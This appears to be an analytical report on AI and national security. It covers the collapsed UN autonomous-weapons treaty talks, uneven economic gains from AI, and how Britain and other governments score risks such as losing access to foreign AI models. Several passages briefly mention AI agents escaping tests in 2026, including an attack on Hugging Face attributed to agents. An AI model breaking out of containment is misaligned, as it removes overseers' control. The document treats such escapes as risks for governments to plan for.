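Many smaller states have tried to limit military AI by law. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, they sought a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the effort.

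The UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It works by consensus among its 128 member states, and Russia objected. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to American opposition as well. On 21 November the members agreed instead to draw up an instrument that may not be legally binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

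The decision gives smaller states a text to work on and a part in the talks, but no new protection before 2028. Until then, the existing laws of war apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The consensus rule gives Panama the same veto as Russia, but a veto is of little use to a state that wants a new rule.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Both treaties changed the behavior of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack and Russia was free to use mines. They could face the same problem with a ban on autonomous weapons. Ukraine has shown how much a smaller army can do with cheap drones, and a country next to Russia would take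 a serious risk by giving up the next generation of them if Russia did not.

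## When economic decline becomes a security risk

A state pays for drones, warships and cyber defence out of its economy, so a state whose economy falls behind a rival's can usually afford less of them. Politicians and technology companies use this fact to argue that being slow to build or adopt AI is a national security risk. Their argument makes five claims:

1. AI raises economic output substantially.
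2. Most of the gains go to countries that own AI companies or adopt AI early.
3. Other countries lose income, tax revenue and skilled people.
4. These losses weaken their defence and political stability.
5. The losses are hard to reverse.

The evidence that the gains are uneven is fairly good. The evidence that they change who can defend themselves is much thinner.

### How much AI adds to output

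Estimates of the productivity gain differ by a factor of ten, mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will take over. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), compares two of them. Both multiply the share of tasks that companies will profitably give to AI within ten years by the labour cost saved on those tasks and by labour's share of all costs, about 57%. Daron Acemoglu of MIT puts the task share at 4.6% and the saving at 27%, for a total gain of about 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put them at 30% and 40%, which gives 6.8%.

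Acemoglu's 4.6% now looks too low because it reflects what AI could do in about 2023, before agents could take on whole programming jobs. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that code changes linked to AI agents on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates from records of how people use Anthropic's models that AI already saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP.

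Saving time does not always increase output. Issuing building permits in an hour instead of a week does not get more houses built if the town is short of builders. Experts at an IMF workshop in 2026 pointed to similar limits, including electricity supply and work that has to be done in person.

Cerutti and colleagues model small and large productivity gains from AI. After ten years, world output is 1.3% higher than it would have been without AI if the gains are small, and nearly 4% higher if they are large. Even 4% is only about 0.4% a year. However, the paper dates from April 2025 and does not model AI that takes over research.

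### Who gets the gains

In this model, a country's gain depends on how many of its people do work that AI can affect, how well its skills, networks and laws prepare it to use AI, and whether it can get the technology.

| Country group | Extra output after ten years, small productivity gains | Extra output after ten years, large productivity gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
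| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and nearby | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Every group gains, so the countries at the bottom fall behind only in relative terms. The table also assumes that everyone can get AI. Cerutti and colleagues ran a second version in which export restrictions halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. In that version, output in those countries was about one percentage point lower after ten years, and the American gain was more than three times that of low-income countries.

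AI use shows a similar divide. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 13.4% in Thailand, according to a summary of Microsoft's latest estimates by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). A Chinese summary of the estimates, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives averages of 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that the share of people using AI is still close to 5% in many low-income countries.

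The gap in AI use between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the North's rate stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 times the South's, so use is growing by about the same proportion in both.

Microsoft's measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. Fan and Nguyen looked at which occupations benefit and found that nearly all the value in developing economies comes from a small group of professionals, while in rich countries it is spread much more widely.

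Poorer countries will not necessarily lag in AI adoption. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that differences in income explain most of the differences in how much countries use its models, but *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) used the same data to show that this does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Language also affects adoption. The share of South Koreans using AI rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft links partly to American models getting better at Korean.

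### Exporters of office work

India and the Philippines sell office work to foreign companies, often by the hour, and AI now does some of that work. So far, India's exports have kept growing. Its central bank reported that software service exports grew 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. A broader measure from Nasscom, the industry association, rose from $233.3 billion to $264.4 billion (Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026)).

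India's big outsourcing companies are doing worse than the country as a whole. Their share index fell about 21% between the start of 2026 and mid-September, and the largest company, TCS, has cut about 12,200 jobs. Crisil, a credit rating agency, expects revenue growth to stay weak for two years as clients use AI to demand lower prices (IANS, 2026, *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals*). S&P, another rating agency, warns that new competitors built around AI could take revenue from these companies within three years (Das, 2026, *IT companies risk losing ground to AI-native firms*).

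Exports can grow even while these companies struggle, because multinationals increasingly hire Indian engineers directly. Huxiu reports that the multinationals' own offices in India now employ about 2.36 million people. An engineer who leaves TCS for an American bank's office in Bangalore still earns a taxable salary in India, so TCS's share price is a poor measure of the risk to the country.

The Philippines is more exposed than India because it depends more on call centres and back-office work. In India, back-office exports barely grew while IT services grew by 12%. The Asset, a finance magazine, quotes a study that found early signs of harm to call centres and outsourcing in both countries. According to the study, companies often wait for clear productivity gains before they reorganise, so today's export figures may understate the eventual harm.

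### Lost tax revenue

If a bank in New York replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the wages and the savings go to New York. If the bank were in Manila, the Philippines would still lose the wages, but its government could tax the bank's higher profits.

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, equivalent to roughly 8% of GDP. If it lost a quarter of its business and nothing replaced it, the economy would shrink by about 2%. The government collects about 15% of GDP in tax, so it would lose revenue equal to about 0.3% of GDP, or almost a quarter of what the country spends on its armed forces. That would be a serious loss for a state in a maritime dispute with China. This estimate of lost revenue is probably too high, because many of the workers would find other jobs and outsourcing companies already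 enjoy tax breaks.

*The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation by a UN Development Programme economist, names the Philippines and Vietnam as countries that face job losses without the savings to cushion them. Rich countries can pay to retrain people. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) predicts that AI will shift income from workers to owners of capital, which would hurt governments that rely on taxing wages.

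Governments can adapt their taxes. Since June 2025, the Philippines has charged foreign digital companies 12% value-added tax on what they sell there. This raises money from AI that Filipinos buy, but not from AI that companies abroad use in place of Filipino workers. American threats against digital taxes also limit how far a small country can extend them.

### Lost people

Countries can easily lose AI specialists, because foreign employers can pay them many times what a ministry or local university can. MacroPolo, an American research group, tracked researchers with work accepted at a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers who took their first degree in India, only about a fifth were working there in 2022. The United Arab Emirates is among the countries gaining AI specialists. Ata reports in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* that the World Bank praised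 the country's strong inflow of AI talent.

Skilled workers who emigrate sometimes return. Morris Chang spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he moved to Taiwan and founded TSMC, and many engineers who built the island's chip industry had trained or worked in the United States. These engineers came back because Taiwan offered them money and serious work. A country that offers neither probably won't get its emigrants back, and its security agencies may be unable to hire anyone who can test the foreign models they use.

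### From slower growth to weaker defence

Suppose two countries start with economies of $1,000 billion each and spend 2% of GDP on defence. One grows by 1.5% a year and the other by 3%. After fifteen years their economies are worth about $1,250 billion and $1,558 billion. The slower-growing economy is 20% smaller, and so is its defence budget, at $25 billion compared with $31 billion.

The slower country still spends a quarter more on defence than it did at the start. It could also match its rival by raising that spending from 2% to 2.5% of GDP. This would be painful but possible, since NATO members agreed in 2025 to aim for 3.5%.

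The gains from AI would also have to be far more unequal than the IMF model predicts to produce such a gap. If the two countries gained from AI as the United States and the EU do in the table, with large productivity gains, the second country's economy would be about 1% smaller than the first's after ten years. If they gained as the United States and low-income countries do, it would be 2.6% smaller. In the example, it is already 14% smaller after ten years.

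The UN Development Programme is more optimistic about AI. Its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. A country that missed all of that gain would fall behind faster than the slower country in the example. But the gain is uncertain, and few countries would miss all of it.

Armies also decay for reasons other than slow growth. Ukraine and Poland had broadly similar incomes per person in 1990, but by 2013 Poland's was about twice Ukraine's. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine's acting defence minister said that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready to fight. Poverty, corruption and years of neglect all contributed to this.

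A shortage of money can also do harm outside the armed forces. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers both AI and skills shortages, warns that long-term problems can make emergencies more likely and more serious. For example, if a government keeps putting off replacing old hospital computers, criminals can attack them more easily.

The link to political stability is less certain. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, has warned that AI could worsen inequality and stoke social tensions (VentureBeat). Research on earlier job losses gives this some support. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2018 that British regions hit harder by Chinese imports were more likely to vote to leave the EU. But a vote that upsets the government falls short of a breakdown of order, and nobody has yet shown that AI job losses have destabilised a state.

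According to Bove (2026), Georgieva has also argued that higher pay at the top can spread to low-wage workers. This is more plausible within a country than between countries, since a waiter in Manila gains very little when an engineer in San Francisco gets a raise.

### How long a lag lasts

In Che and colleagues' model, the divergence between advanced and poorer economies is temporary but could last a long time. Advanced economies adopt AI first and immediately grow faster. Poorer economies adopt it later, and until they do, the rising cost of capital slows their growth. Reforms that improve skills and productivity help them adopt AI sooner and gain more from it.

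There is historical evidence for both sides. Schellekens cites work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but that rich countries have continued to use them more intensively. Cerutti and colleagues give the counterexample of M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, which spread quickly because few Kenyans had bank branches nearby.

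A lag in using AI is probably the easiest to fix. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from about 26% to 40.6% in a year, and a firm in Nairobi can start using an open-weight model as soon as it is released. An industry that has closed is much harder to restart, because its workers have moved on and its customers have found other suppliers.

### Owning AI companies or using AI well

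Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a nation's AI power by its computing power and its number of frontier models, and its sovereignty by how much of each it controls. They argue that a country that buys aircraft it cannot build always depends on the seller, and that AI is similar. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes the risk that middle-income countries will get stuck hosting data centres and labelling data for low pay while imported software displaces their own firms.

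In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economy than by dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use machine tools across trades. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also stresses use, and attributes the leading countries' position to their early investment in digital networks, training and government use of AI. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

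The United States is a good test of the two views because Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* ranks it first in AI innovation but only 21st in use. It still gains the most in the IMF model. But the model assumes every country has the same access to AI, so that lead comes from its mix of jobs and its preparedness, not from being home to OpenAI or Nvidia.

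Using AI well probably matters more for a country's income than owning it, as long as developers compete. Suppose a Lisbon accountant saves $100 of work a month with a $20 subscription. Portugal keeps $80 of the benefit without owning the AI. A developer with no competitors could charge $90, and then ownership would matter a great deal. Open-weight models make such pricing less likely, because many companies can run them and undercut one another. Ownership matters more than use for control, because a country that uses foreign AI well can still lose access to it overnight.

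### Telling a security risk from a request for subsidy

AI companies have good reason to describe their commercial problems as threats to the nation, because governments spend more freely on security. Officials can ask four questions of anyone who makes this claim:

1. What would the state be unable to do without this programme, and in what event?
2. Could it find a substitute before the damage became serious?
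3. Would the money give the state something it could use in that event, such as reserved computers or its own copy of a model?
4. Would a rival company meet the need just as well?

Anyone who claims that economic decline is a security risk should be able to name something the state could not do, such as process tax payments if an American service stopped. "We would be less competitive" is too vague. If a rival company would serve equally well, the state needs the capability rather than the particular company, and it should invite bids.

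Canada announced its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, a C$2 billion programme, in December 2024. The programme's first project gave Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, up to C$240 million to buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada, but an American company, CoreWeave, was to run the centre.

The Cohere project was mainly a subsidy to help a promising company grow, though it also had some security rationale. The American order of June 2026 cut off Canadians along with everyone else, and Cohere has few Canadian rivals that build general-purpose models, so the government could not easily have chosen another domestic supplier. But Canadian agencies could run an open-weight model for much of the same work, and Washington could put pressure on CoreWeave as it did on Anthropic. The subsidy may be a good use of public money, but Canada should compare it with other ways to raise growth,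 such as training or better power grids.

The strategy also set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, which are easier to justify as a security measure. The chips would still come from American companies, but once installed they would keep working if Washington stopped selling more. Canada would need to decide in advance which agencies could take over the machines in an emergency and which models the machines would run. The Cohere money could also have served as a security measure if the government had used it to buy a copy of Cohere's models and the right to run them on these supercomputers.

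## How governments identify and rate these risks

In the same budget round, a government may get requests for a public supercomputer, more cyber defenders and a bigger reserve of banknotes, and each ministry will call its request vital to national security. To choose among them, officials need a way to compare dangers as different as foreign export controls and floods.

### Threat assessments and risk assessments

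Intelligence services write threat assessments, which judge what particular actors want to do and can do. American agencies publish one every year. PRIA's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary on the latest edition, reports that the agencies treat AI as central to competition between states and cover hackers who prepare attacks on American infrastructure.

A national risk assessment covers accidents and natural disasters as well as deliberate threats. It estimates how likely each event is and how much it would harm the country, so officials can put a flood and a cyberattack on the same chart. Threat assessments supply part of the evidence because they help officials judge how likely an attack is.

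Two of the risks from foreign AI fit neither kind of document well. Access withdrawal would probably come from a friendly government, while intelligence services mostly watch hostile ones. Denmark's military intelligence service is unusual in having written about American pressure on allies. When AI agents escape from a test, there is no intent to assess, and the record is too short to estimate a frequency the way hydrologists do for floods.

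### How Britain scores a risk

Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008 and explains its method in unusual detail. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July as the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

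Experts inside and outside government first suggest risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk then goes to a lead department, which must rate it and plan the response. The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telephones for several weeks.

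The department next estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards the period is five years, and officials rely on data, modelling and expert judgement. For malicious risks it is two years, because these threats can change much faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, analysts weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and turn the result into a percentage.

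The percentage determines a likelihood score from 1 to 5. The last two columns of this table convert the official bands into yearly chances, assuming the same chance every year.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance if malicious (two years) | Yearly chance if not (five years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
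| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1–5.6% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13.4% | Over 5.6% |

Officials also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They rate seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, lost essential services, economic damage and harm to international relations, and combine the ratings into one number. A cyberattack on British data centres, for example, has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

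Expert panels, each with an independent chair and members from inside and outside government, then challenge the result. They look for weak evidence and for departments that have scored similar harm differently. Each score also gets a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines around a dot on the chart. For a widespread digital outage, the lines run from a 1% chance to over 25% and from moderate to catastrophic impact, which means the government is very uncertain about both likelihood and impact.

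### Scoring the loss of a foreign model

Suppose British analysts think there is a 10% chance in any year that the US government will cut off Britain's access to the newest American models for at least a month. The chance of at least one cutoff over two years is then 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which gives a likelihood score of 4. Over five years the chance is 41%, which gives a 5, the highest score.

The analysts would have the same beliefs in both cases. The score depends only on whether they label the withdrawal malicious, and this happens for any yearly chance between about 5.6% and 13.4%. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the register describes a chance of 5–25% as "highly unlikely", so a minister could read that phrase about an event with nearly a one-in-five chance of happening within about two years.

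The choice of scenario affects the rating even more than the choice of period. The June 2026 order affected two models from one company for 18 days. A department could instead write a scenario in which every closed American model becomes unavailable for six months. If the chance of that is 1% a year, it is 2% over two years and 4.9% over five, so the likelihood score is 3 either way, but the impact score would be much higher. A department that wants to draw attention to the risk, or away from it, therefore has a lot of freedom to do so without saying anything false.

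The British method partly addresses this by allowing several scenarios for one risk when they need different planning. The register has three for flooding, for example. A short loss of access to one American AI model and a long loss of access to all of them would also need different plans, because a hospital could switch to another American supplier only in the first case.

Preparation should lower a risk's impact score but leave its likelihood score unchanged. For example, a hospital that already runs an open-weight model on its own machines would suffer less harm if the United States cut off access to an American model, even though the cutoff is just as likely.

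### Whether an ally's decision counts as malicious

The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis defines state threats as hostile acts short of war that go beyond "peaceful diplomacy and expected statecraft". The June order was deliberate, but its stated purpose was to keep a dangerous capability from the wrong users, and nobody has shown that Washington meant to harm British hospitals. Britain has export controls of its own, so it would also struggle to argue that a licence requirement goes beyond expected statecraft.

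However, the method for malicious risks suits a withdrawal much better than the method for accidents. Physical measurements and engineering models can't predict an export order. It depends on the same three things that analysts assess for an attack: the American government's intent, which changes with presidents and crises; its capability, which it demonstrated in June; and how dependent the target is.

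A state can also withhold an AI model to coerce another government. If Washington refused to restore access to a model until Parliament repealed a tax, few people would consider that expected statecraft. The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, also defines coercion by its purpose. It covers any non-EU country, including an ally, that uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state to change a decision.

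"Deliberate" would therefore be a better label than "malicious". A government can change its mind quickly for good reasons as well as bad ones, which favours the two-year period. But a hospital signing a seven-year software contract cares about a longer period. Publishing both scores is probably sensible, since the second is quick to calculate.

For AI accidents, by contrast, the assessment period is too long. An AI's escape from a test is not malicious, so analysts would estimate its likelihood over five years, on the reasoning that hazards such as floods and industrial fires change slowly, but AI changes quickly. An analyst making a five-year estimate in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT existed, would have had to guess how often AI agents would break out of tests in the summer of 2026.

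### Where AI appears in British registers

The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing pressure rather than a sudden emergency. Its 2020 risk register included chronic risks, but the 2023 edition dropped them, and in July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis covering 26 of them. The analysis uses workshops and future scenarios instead of probability scores, which the government thought worked badly for slow, connected problems.

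The analysis has four pages on AI, which cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, disinformation, bias and job losses that shrink the tax base. They do not mention loss of control or the withdrawal of a foreign model. An entry on dominant technology companies covers a related risk, reliance on a few suppliers, and says that two companies had 70–90% of the British cloud market in 2023. It includes a scenario in which those companies threaten to leave unless Britain cuts taxes and regulation, but not one in which a foreign government orders them to stop serving British customers, which happened eleven months later.

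The July 2026 register again describes AI as a chronic risk and as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier. According to Defence Online (2026), the government added seven risks to this edition, including cyberattacks on water companies, data centres and police systems, and election interference. Another is "digital resilience failure", based on the July 2024 global outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The guide's chart rates digital resilience failure 4 for both likelihood and impact.

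None of the announced additions covers loss of control or access withdrawal, and neither appears in the guide's list of the most significant risks. A long AI outage might partly fit under digital resilience failure, but the plans for it could be quite different. CrowdStrike published a fix within hours and wanted to get its customers running again, whereas a supplier may be forbidden to help after an export order.

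The government has also said it leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. The classified version might therefore include an American cut-off, but a hospital manager would have no way to know.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would, but replied that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact for them. In March, Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told another questioner that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI, and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (AISI).

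Ministers became more specific after the summer's accidents. In a letter on 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked what the government had concluded from the Hugging Face attack and whether reporting rules were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan told Parliament that AI could pose a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if it advanced faster than the means of controlling it (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents.

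Narayan said that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which suggests that similar ones are unlikely once developers follow it. But he also said that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their countries, so a department that took compliance as proof of low vulnerability would score the risk too low. Even a specialist government body can make these mistakes. AISI itself had one of the accidents, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

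The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that by 12 October the British government was considering whether new cyber security legislation should cover loss of control over AI, and how organisations could report near misses. It also notes that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

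This is a reasonable response, and it shows that ministers can spend money on a risk that has no score of its own in the public register. But the chronic label is still a poor fit. Although dependence on foreign AI is chronic because it builds up over years, a model escaping or the US government suddenly cutting off a service would be an acute event by the government's own definition.

The two lists are connected, because departments have to show how chronic risks such as AI affect each acute risk whenever they update the register. This works well for a cyberattack, which already has an entry and a department in charge, but less well for an event with no entry, because nobody is responsible for the update. A withdrawal would involve the diplomats who deal with Washington, the officials who understand AI and the health service that loses its software, and each could reasonably expect another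 to take the lead.

### What other governments do

The Netherlands gives much of this work to a network of research institutes and government bodies, including the national public health institute and the intelligence services. The network rates how each scenario would affect six national interests, such as territorial security and the international legal order. An outside network has less reason than a ministry to play down a danger the ministry failed to prevent.

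The Dutch method guide of 2009 used wider likelihood bands than Britain does, each covering a tenfold range. Both the 19% and the 41% from the example would have fallen in the band from 5% to 50%, so the label would no longer decide the score. But the method would also treat a 6% risk and a 49% risk as equally likely. The guide told analysts to judge the likelihood of deliberate acts by the strength of the indications. Before June 2026 they would have had few concrete indications of a withdrawal, and now they have a precedent.

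Canada's National Risk Profile is narrower. Its first edition, in 2023, covered earthquakes, wildfires and floods, and the government assesses cyber threats in separate publications. A profile built around natural disasters would have no obvious place to record that Canadians had lost access to two American AI models overnight.

Singapore puts more effort into spotting new risks early. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, its national security secretariat set up the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, in which analysts use software to search large amounts of information for weak signs of trouble. Analysts in such a programme might have noticed a report of AI agents misbehaving in a test before anyone could estimate the probability of the risk. But Singapore does not publish a scored register like Britain's, so outsiders cannot check what the analysts found or what officials did about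 it.

CISC, an Australian government centre, publishes an annual risk review for the owners of critical infrastructure. In its *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review 2025* (2025), CISC says it uses scenario analysis to forecast how risks will change.

The European Union tells its members what to examine but lets them score the risks themselves. A 2022 directive on critical services required each country to complete a risk assessment by 17 January 2026 and to repeat it at least every four years. Governments must consider, among other things, how far sectors such as energy and health depend on organisations in non-EU countries. This includes dependence on an American AI supplier, whether it might fail because of an export order, a bankruptcy or a fire, so governments can assess the risk without first deciding whether the US government is malicious.

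The European question is the most useful of these approaches for access withdrawal, and a government with very few analysts could copy it. Officials would list the services the country cannot do without and who abroad could stop each one. The list would not show how likely a withdrawal is, but a small country may have no good estimate of that anyway.

### What is wrong with risk matrices

Britain plots its scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of such grids. Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can also rate the smaller risk higher. He found that when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are rare, as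 is common, a matrix can do worse than picking at random.

British scores can produce the same error. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on hospitals has a 24% chance of killing 190 people, and an escaped AI agent has a 6% chance of disrupting the power grid and killing 210. Both score 4 for likelihood. On deaths alone, the attack scores 3 for impact and the escape scores 4, because the boundary between those scores is 200 deaths. The escape therefore ranks higher, even though its expected toll is about 13 deaths, compared with about 46 for the attack.

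Better scales partly answer this criticism of risk matrices. E. S. Levine argued in 2012 that matrices work better when each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Britain's scales for likelihood and deaths both do this, and each likelihood band is about five times the one below. If both scales rise fivefold at each step, a risk whose two scores total at least two more than another's has the higher expected number of deaths. The totals in the example are 7 and 8, which are too close to show which risk is greater. Readers who ignore small differences between totals will therefore avoid the worst mistakes.

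The grid works poorly at its edges, where the most extreme AI risks would go. The highest impact score has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 1,100 people and a loss of control over AI that killed millions would both get a 5. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a chance of one in 600 gets the same rating as one in a million. Governments could add a sixth impact score, but experts disagree so much about the worst AI scenarios that they might argue about which band to use.

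Defenders of the register also say it is more a planning tool than a ranking. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the official Roger Hargreaves called the classified assessment the starting point for all the government's emergency preparation. Because the assessment gave prominence to chemical and similar attacks, Britain already had capabilities it could use when Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in 2018.

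The Salisbury attack is good evidence that listing a risk can help, since the response did not depend on whether someone had scored the attack a 2 or a 3. It also gives more reason to worry about a missing entry than about an inaccurate score. The ranking still matters in practice, because the government selects its "most significant" risks by likelihood and impact, and a busy minister will probably read that list first.

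*Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, criticised the 2020 edition for listing bad events without a good enough system for managing them. The government has since published a resilience plan and progress reports, which partly address the criticism. For loss of control, work on managing the risk began before the register caught up, as the response team received funding before the risk had a public score.

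### Risks that happen together

A risk matrix plots each risk separately, but one crisis can cause several. Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a major cyberattack and a 10% chance of losing access to American AI models. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 1%. If a conflict over Taiwan could cause both, the chance of losing access might be 40% in a year with a major attack, and the chance of both would be 4%. Over two years, that difference raises the likelihood score from 3 to 4. The two events would also do more damage together than separately, because defenders would lose their tools when they most needed them.

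Britain's Covid-19 inquiry criticised this weakness in 2024 and recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and analyse how risks could make one another worse. The pandemic had shown both problems. Officials had based their main scenario on influenza, so they had prepared for a disease that behaved differently from Covid-19. The Cabinet Office says it now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

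A scenario that copies the June 2026 withdrawal could mislead planners in the same way. They would prepare for another short loss of one company's newest models, but the next order might cover every American developer.

Officials can reply that no government could score every combination. With 95 risks there are 4,465 pairs, and most, such as a heatwave and an attack on a satellite, have little to do with each other. Britain deals with this by planning for consequences that many risks share, such as a power cut. It makes sense to do the same for AI and examine only a few combinations in depth, including a withdrawal during a cyberattack.

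### How quickly a register goes out of date

Britain's National Risk Register listed 38 risks in 2020 and 89 in 2023, according to CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. The list grew largely because the government published many risks that it had previously kept secret. The 2020 scores also covered only the next two years for every risk, so readers cannot compare them directly with later scores.

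Scores can also change because of new analysis. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for losing drinking water to 5, after it found that essential services would suffer much more than it had thought. The old score was therefore wrong, and others probably are too. Updates to the register are meant to find such errors, so it makes sense to treat the first score for any new AI risk as provisional.

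A risk register may be out of date within days. In July 2026, Britain published its register two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Chronic Risks Analysis will probably become more outdated, because the government has promised a new edition only before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

Britain says it now updates its assessment continuously and publishes when it needs to. For AI, it could also decide in advance which events would trigger a new score, such as a foreign order that cuts off British users or an AI agent that gets into a British network. Officials would then not have to wait for the next edition to correct an outdated estimate.

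### Naming an ally

A public entry called "the United States withdraws AI services" would create a diplomatic problem. It would make headlines in both countries, possibly in the same week that Britain needed a favour from the White House, as it did in September when it wanted AISI's early access restored. Some officials might also worry that the US government could learn from the published score how much pressure a cut-off would put on Britain.

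The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register grouped similar sensitive risks and plotted only their average scores. This protects sensitive information but can hide the most serious risk in a group. For example, suppose a group contained two risks: an adversary cutting off access to AI, scored 2 for both likelihood and impact, and an ally doing the same, scored 4 for both. Readers would see a single dot at 3 and could not tell that the cut-off by an ally was rated higher.

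In its 2019 security assessment of 5G mobile networks, the European Union took the better approach of listing what makes a supplier risky rather than naming China, which was widely understood to be the concern. The list included close links to a foreign government and laws in the supplier's home country that lack democratic checks. Each member state could apply the list itself.

A register could similarly describe the loss of a foreign AI service without giving a cause, which would also give a better idea of how likely the loss is. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that an American order cuts off the service, a 3% chance that the developer decides to stop it, and a 2% chance of a long technical failure. If officials score these causes separately over two years, they get a 4, a 4 and a 3. The chance that at least one happens in that period is about 27%, which scores a 5.

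If an entry leaves out the cause, people may prepare for the mildest one. A hospital manager who reads "loss of an AI service" may think of an afternoon's outage. The entry should say how long the loss lasts and how many suppliers it affects, for example "all closed models from one country for 90 days". Readers would guess which country it meant, since only two could do this, but the manager would know what to plan for.

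## Ways to reduce dependence, and what each costs

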